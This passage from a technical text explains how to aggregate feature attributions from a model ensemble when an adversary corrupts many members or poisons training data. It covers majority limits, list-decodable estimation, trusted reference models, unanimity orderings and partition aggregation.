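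All the votes in this ensemble come from one base model. An adversary who replaces that model can change every vote without altering a word of the input, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

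## When most of the members are corrupted

The rules discussed so far need an honest majority to return one reliable consensus, and no other rule can avoid this requirement. Once the adversary controls half of the members, it may be impossible to tell from the attributions alone which half is honest.

### Why one half is the limit

Suppose 12 of 24 members give salary 0.20 of the total importance and the other 12 give it 0.60. Either group could be the honest one. The combining rule receives the same 24 numbers in both cases, so it returns the same result T, and

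$$|T-0.20|+|T-0.60|\ \ge\ 0.40.$$

T is therefore wrong by 0.20 or more in at least one of the two cases. The midpoint, 0.40, is off by 0.20 in both cases, but no member reported that value. Choosing a group by coin toss is right half the time. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same argument about datasets. If the false half has the same distribution as the real half except for a large shift, nothing in the data shows which half is real.

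The argument works for any number of members and any combining rule, but it does need these assumptions:

- The rule sees only the attributions, with no trusted model or record of where each member came from.
- Both 0.20 and 0.60 are plausible. A lender who knew that salary's share could not exceed 0.5 would reject the second group.
- The analyst can't rule out that half the members are corrupted.
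- The adversary can imitate honest members in every respect, including how much they vary.
- The rule must return a single answer.

The earlier proof that 13 corrupted members out of 25 can break a rule makes a different assumption, that the rule is translation equivariant, meaning that its output shifts by the same amount when every value does. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) extends that proof to other kinds of estimate and points out how much the result depends on the assumption. If the analyst knows the range of possible values, a rule can have a breakdown point of 1. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Oja, 2005) gives the extreme case of a rule that ignores the data and always returns the same number.

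Attribution shares range from 0 to 1, but knowing this helps little. If half the members report 0 and half report 1, either half could be the corrupted one, so every rule has an error of at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. A rule that always returns 0.5 never has a larger error than that, and it uses none of the reports.

The limit also depends on the assumption about imitation. Davies and Gather consider the values 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 together with an exact copy of them shifted far away. Every translation equivariant rule breaks down on this sample. If the copy of 1.5 is off by 0.01, the two groups have different spacing, and a rule could use that difference to choose between them. An adversary who sees the honest values can copy them exactly and leave no such difference. A second commentary, also called *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, defends the limit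 by arguing that breakdown is a worst-case concept.

Knowing exactly how many members are corrupted may not help. Suppose the analyst knows that 20 of 25 members are corrupted. If all 20 report the same false value, the remaining five must be honest. But the adversary can instead form four groups of five, each a shifted copy of the honest group. The analyst then sees five equally credible groups and has a one-in-five chance of choosing the right one.

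### Trimming past one half

When all the corrupted values lie above the honest ones and k is greater than g, trimming changes the corrupted share from k/M to (k − g)/(M − 2g), as calculated earlier. Trimming makes the share larger if

$$\frac{k-g}{M-2g}>\frac{k}{M}.$$

Multiplying out gives Mk − Mg > Mk − 2kg, which simplifies to k > M/2. When more than half of the members are corrupted, trimming removes the same number of values from each end, but the honest members are the smaller group, so they lose a larger fraction of their values.

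In the table, 20 of 25 members are corrupted and report 1.0, while the five honest members all report 0.20.

| Rule | Corrupted share of the values averaged | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20/25 = 80% | 0.84 |
| Trimmed mean, g = 1 | 19/23 = 83% | 0.86 |
| Trimmed mean, g = 3 | 17/19 = 89% | 0.92 |
| Trimmed mean, g = 5 | 15/15 = 100% | 1.00 |
| Median | 1/1 = 100% | 1.00 |

The plain mean is badly wrong, but it still includes some information from the uncorrupted models. Trimming five values from each end removes all of that information, as may have happened at 80% contamination in Caraker and colleagues' sweep. Their advice to use a median or trimmed mean when some models may be corrupted applies only if most of the models are uncorrupted.

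The result also depends on the corrupted values being close together. If ten were far too high and ten far too low, trimming five from each end would reduce the corrupted share from 80% to 67%, and the median would be an uncorrupted value. But an adversary who wants to promote a feature has no reason to split the values this way.

### Returning several candidates

An analyst who can't identify the honest group can still list the groups that might be honest. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return a list of at most m answers, at least one of which is within a stated error of the truth. The list's length depends mainly on the honest share, α = 1 − k/M.

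A simple procedure shows how this works for one feature and a small ensemble. Suppose at least five of 25 members are honest and their attributions for salary all fall within a range of width w.

1. Find any five members whose values fit within a range of width w, and add the middle of that range to the list.
2. Remove those five members and repeat until no such group remains.

Each candidate uses up five members, so the list has at most five entries. The procedure can't stop while all five honest members remain, because they would form another group, so at least one of them must be in a group on the list. That group's midpoint is within w/2 of the honest member's value, which is within w/2 of the middle of the honest range. One candidate is therefore within w of the middle of the honest range, whatever the adversary reports.

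If the honest values are near 0.20 and the 20 corrupted values are all 1.0, the list contains 0.20 and up to four copies of 1.0, which the analyst can merge. The lender learns that salary accounts for either about a fifth of the importance or all of it. The trimmed mean with g = 5 would have returned only the false value of 1.0.

Interchangeable features make the list less useful. If salary has 67 points of importance in some honest members and 33 in others, w must be at least 34 points to cover them all. A narrower range could split the honest members into two clusters of fewer than five each, and the list might then include neither.

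For whole attribution vectors, *Learning from Untrusted Data* proves that the error can be kept to order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, if σ² bounds the variance in every direction. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) gives a corresponding list length of order 1/α. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the error can fall to order √log(1/α). The table omits constant factors, so it shows only how these quantities grow as the honest share α shrinks.

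| Honest members of 25 | Honest share α | Candidates, 1/α | Error, bounded variance | Error, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 1.6σ | 1.0σ |
| 5 | 20% | 5 | 2.2σ | 1.3σ |
| 1 | 4% | 25 | 5.0σ | 1.8σ |

With a single honest member, the list is as long as the ensemble, so it is no more useful than the original attributions.

Counting shows why the list can be short for normal data. A candidate is credible only if a share α of all the values could have come from its distribution. Suppose the candidates are far enough apart that at least half of each one's distribution lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Then at least α/2 of the values must lie closest to each candidate. Each value is counted for only one candidate, so there can be at most 2/α candidates, or ten when α is 0.2.

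Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can be more accurate. For normal data, an error of η requires a list of about

$$L=\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\eta^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates, and they prove that no method can do much better in general. If the hidden constant were 1 and α were 0.2, an error of one standard deviation would take about 13 candidates and an error of half a standard deviation about 32,000. The length doesn't depend on the number of features. For one feature, a much shorter list is enough, because an evenly spaced grid can cover the plausible values.

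These theorems are not designed for ensembles of 25. Chen and colleagues' efficient algorithm needs a sample of at least exp(L), which is over 400,000 for L = 13. One step in Charikar and colleagues' proof succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−n/64), where n is the number of honest members. This bound is only 7.5% for five honest members, and reaching 95% takes 192. Both papers also assume that the honest values are a random sample, but the adversary considered here can choose which honest members to replace.

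### Using trusted models to choose

A lender could choose from the list by training a few models itself on data it trusts and computing their SHAP values. Charikar and colleagues use the term semi-verified learning for this setting, where a small verified sample accompanies a large untrusted one. About log(m) verified points should be enough to choose among m candidates.

The number of trusted models needed in practice depends on how far apart the candidates are. Suppose honest attributions have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the candidates are 0.20 and 1.0, one trusted model is almost always enough to distinguish them. If they are 0.20 and 0.25, a single trusted model's attribution would be closer to the wrong candidate 31% of the time, and reducing this error rate below 5% would require averaging at least 11 trusted models.

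With 11 trusted models, the lender could average those and discard the rest, and the average would have a standard error of only 0.015 for each feature. The untrusted members become more useful when there are many features and few trusted models. With 50 independent features, the average of t trusted models has a typical total error of σ√(50/t). If we ignore constants, it would take about 31 trusted models to match the error of 1.3σ shown in the table for five honest members. Choosing among five widely separated candidates takes far fewer trusted models.

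Experiments in federated learning, where a server combines model updates from many clients, support using both sources. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) compared training on 1,500 trusted images alone with a method that also used updates from clients, 60% of which had trained on false labels. Accuracy was 0.609 with the trusted images alone and 0.913 with the combined method. Under what appear to be the same conditions, the appendix that reports this result also gives the combined method accuracies of only 0.838 to 0.844 with trusted sets of 100 to 2,000 images. These are still well above 0.609, and their narrow range suggests that a small trusted set can be enough.

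*FedGuard* (2025) describes a related method, FLTrust, which scores each client by how closely its update's direction matches that of an update the server computes from trusted data. A lender could score attribution vectors the same way, using cosine similarity. In the invented example below, one honest member has swapped two interchangeable features and a corrupted member has promoted age.

| | Income | Debt ratio | Age | Similarity to trusted model |
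|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest member | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Crude corruption | 0 | 4 | 100 | 0.16 |
| Moderate corruption | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.93 |

The score detects the crude corruption, but the moderately corrupted member scores slightly higher than the honest one, even though it ranks age above the debt ratio. A trusted model can therefore rule out distant candidates more reliably than it can detect small changes.

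The reference must also test the attributions themselves. *Bant* (2025) assumes only that at least one client is honest at each step and relies on a trial loss computed from a small dataset. Like DASH's accuracy filter, this loss would not detect false attributions in a member that predicts well.

### Asserting only what every member supports

Another option is to give up a complete ranking. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, place one feature above another only if it ranks higher in every model that performs well. Otherwise, the two are incomparable.

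Five neural networks trained on simulated data, in which features x₁ and x₂ have symmetrical roles, illustrate the unanimity rule. For the case examined, four networks ranked x₂ first and one ranked x₁ first. That one network had the second-lowest prediction error, so there was no reason to dismiss it. The mean attributions (4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁) and the average ranks both put x₂ above x₁, an order that the symmetry of the data does not support. The unanimity rule left the pair unordered but still put both features above x₃, as all five networks did. It excluded x₄, which had no effect on the outcome, because the sign of its attribution differed between networks.

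Unanimous orderings never contradict one another, because if every member ranks A above B and B above C, every member also ranks A above C. Majority votes can form a cycle. With the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Laberge and colleagues also prove that the mean attributions and average ranks preserve every unanimous ordering, so requiring unanimity can only remove orderings that averaging would give.

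Requiring unanimity gives strong protection against false claims, because a single uncorrupted member can block any ordering that its attributions contradict, even if the other 24 are corrupted. The uncorrupted member's attributions may also be wrong, so unanimity doesn't guarantee that the ordering is true.

But requiring unanimity also lets one corrupted member remove every pairwise comparison by reversing the order on which the others agree. With 50 features, that would remove 1,225 comparisons. Unanimity is hard to reach even without an adversary. If 100 independent members each order a pair correctly 98% of the time, they all do so only 13% of the time.

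Requiring the support of q members instead of all M doesn't avoid the majority limit. To prevent k corrupted members from producing an ordering that no honest member supports, q must be greater than k. To prevent them from blocking an ordering that every honest member supports, q can't exceed M − k. Both conditions can hold only if k is less than M/2. With 20 of 25 members corrupted, q would have to be at least 21 to meet the first condition and at most 5 to meet the second.

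Laberge and colleagues' full method avoids submitted votes. It searches the whole Rashomon set for a model that would reverse the ordering. For additive regression, where each feature contributes separately to the prediction, the search has an exact solution. Let D be the difference in importance between two features in the best-fitting model, and let ε be the largest loss allowed. If all the models agree on the signs of both attributions, the ordering stands when

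$$D\ \ge\ c\sqrt{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{best}}},$$

where ε_best is the best model's loss and c depends on the data and the two features. Allowing four times as much extra loss doubles the difference needed, so a more tolerant analyst can assert fewer orderings. In a test on house prices, the method left garage area out of the explanation for the cheapest house because the models disagreed on the sign of its attribution.

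An analyst who runs this search doesn't use submitted members, so an adversary has none to corrupt, but the analyst must still trust the data and the software. Laberge and colleagues provide the method for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for boosted trees.

### Limiting the reach of poisoned data

If all the members train on the same dataset, one poisoned record can affect them all. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prevent this by dividing the records into parts and training one model on each. A hash function, which turns a record's contents into a number, assigns each record to a part. The assignment depends only on that record, so adding or removing others can't change its part. Training must also be deterministic, so they sort the records and fix each model's random seed.

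An inserted or deleted record then changes one part and can corrupt at most one member. Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, so it can affect two. With r insertions or deletions,

$$k\le r\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k}{M}\le\frac{r}{M}.$$

For example, suppose a lender divides 10,000 applications among 25 members, about 400 each. Twelve inserted records can corrupt at most 12 members, which the median tolerates. Six altered records can also corrupt at most 12. The guarantee ends at 13 insertions, or 0.13% of the data, although a real attacker may need many more records to control 13 members.

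A vote on the top feature has a similar guarantee. If 20 members put income first and five put the debt ratio first, income leads by 15, and each corrupted member can reduce that lead by at most two. Seven inserted records therefore can't change the winner, but eight might. Levine and Feizi prove this rule for classification, and the same counting works for any vote. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of members.

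The records need not be statistically independent, but changing one must not alter where another is assigned. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the argument to networks of linked records.

### The cost in accuracy

Each member learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and provably protected.

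| Dataset | Members | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

On MNIST, the vote stayed accurate even when individual members were poor. On CIFAR-10, adding members reduced both accuracy and protection, because weaker members agreed less often. With 1,000 members, the vote classified fewer than half the images correctly, so the last measure does not apply.

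Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that accuracy fell more steeply on a harder task with 1,000 classes. A single model trained on all the data had an accuracy of 52.5%. Dividing the data among three members cut this to 35.9%, and dividing it among 16 cut it to 18.3%. They suggest estimating the maximum number of members by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of records one model needs to reach the target accuracy. If 2,000 loan applications are enough for a good model, a lender with 50,000 could train about 25 members. Dividing the 569 Breast Cancer samples among 25 members would give each only 22 or 23.

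Splitting the training data may harm attributions and predictions to different degrees. Members trained on separate random samples no longer share sampling error, so averaging can reduce it. If the sampling variance of an attribution is inversely proportional to the number of records, each of 25 members has 25 times the variance of a model trained on all the data, and averaging their attributions brings the variance back to the original level. But averaging can't correct a systematic error that all the small-sample models share, such as missing a weak effect. Poor members can also go unnoticed when the vote is accurate, and their attributions still enter the consensus.

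If only the outcome labels are untrustworthy, the ensemble can lose much less accuracy. Levine and Feizi had every member learn general patterns from all the images without labels, then use the labels from only its own part of the data. With 1,000 members, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.5% to 89.0%.

Fewer members are also needed if each can withstand some poisoning. The counting argument treats a member as lost after one bad record. If each of 25 members could withstand three, the adversary would need four for each of 13 members, or 52 in total. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses this kind of information for changed labels. It found that, with robust members, splitting the data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022)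 argues that training members separately is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if each learns as efficiently as possible from its data, but this depends on an unproved conjecture.

Heavier poisoning can reach every part, and the counting guarantee then no longer applies. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) tested 15 members under such conditions. Targeted errors stayed below 1% with up to 15% of the training data poisoned, but rose to 28% with 40% poisoned. The protection at lower levels was observed in the experiment but not guaranteed by the theorem.

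*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the features, rather than the records, among the members. An adversary who controls one feature can then affect only one member, even by altering that feature in every record. This protects predictions but doesn't suit consensus attributions, because each feature appears in only one member and its attribution there can't be averaged or compared with others.

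### When the adversary replaces finished models

Training the models on separate data limits only what an adversary can do by tampering with the training records. Someone who can replace 20 of the 25 finished models, or overwrite their SHAP values, controls 80% of the ensemble without altering any applications. A change to the shared training software could affect all 25 models.

Deterministic training makes replaced models easier to find. If the lender still has the original data and software, it can retrain a member, recompute its SHAP values and compare them with those submitted. Each check uses only a twenty-fifth of the data. If 20 of the 25 members have been replaced, the chance that two random checks find none of them is only 3.3%. If five have been replaced, even ten checks have a 5.7% chance of finding none, but the median can tolerate five corrupted members.
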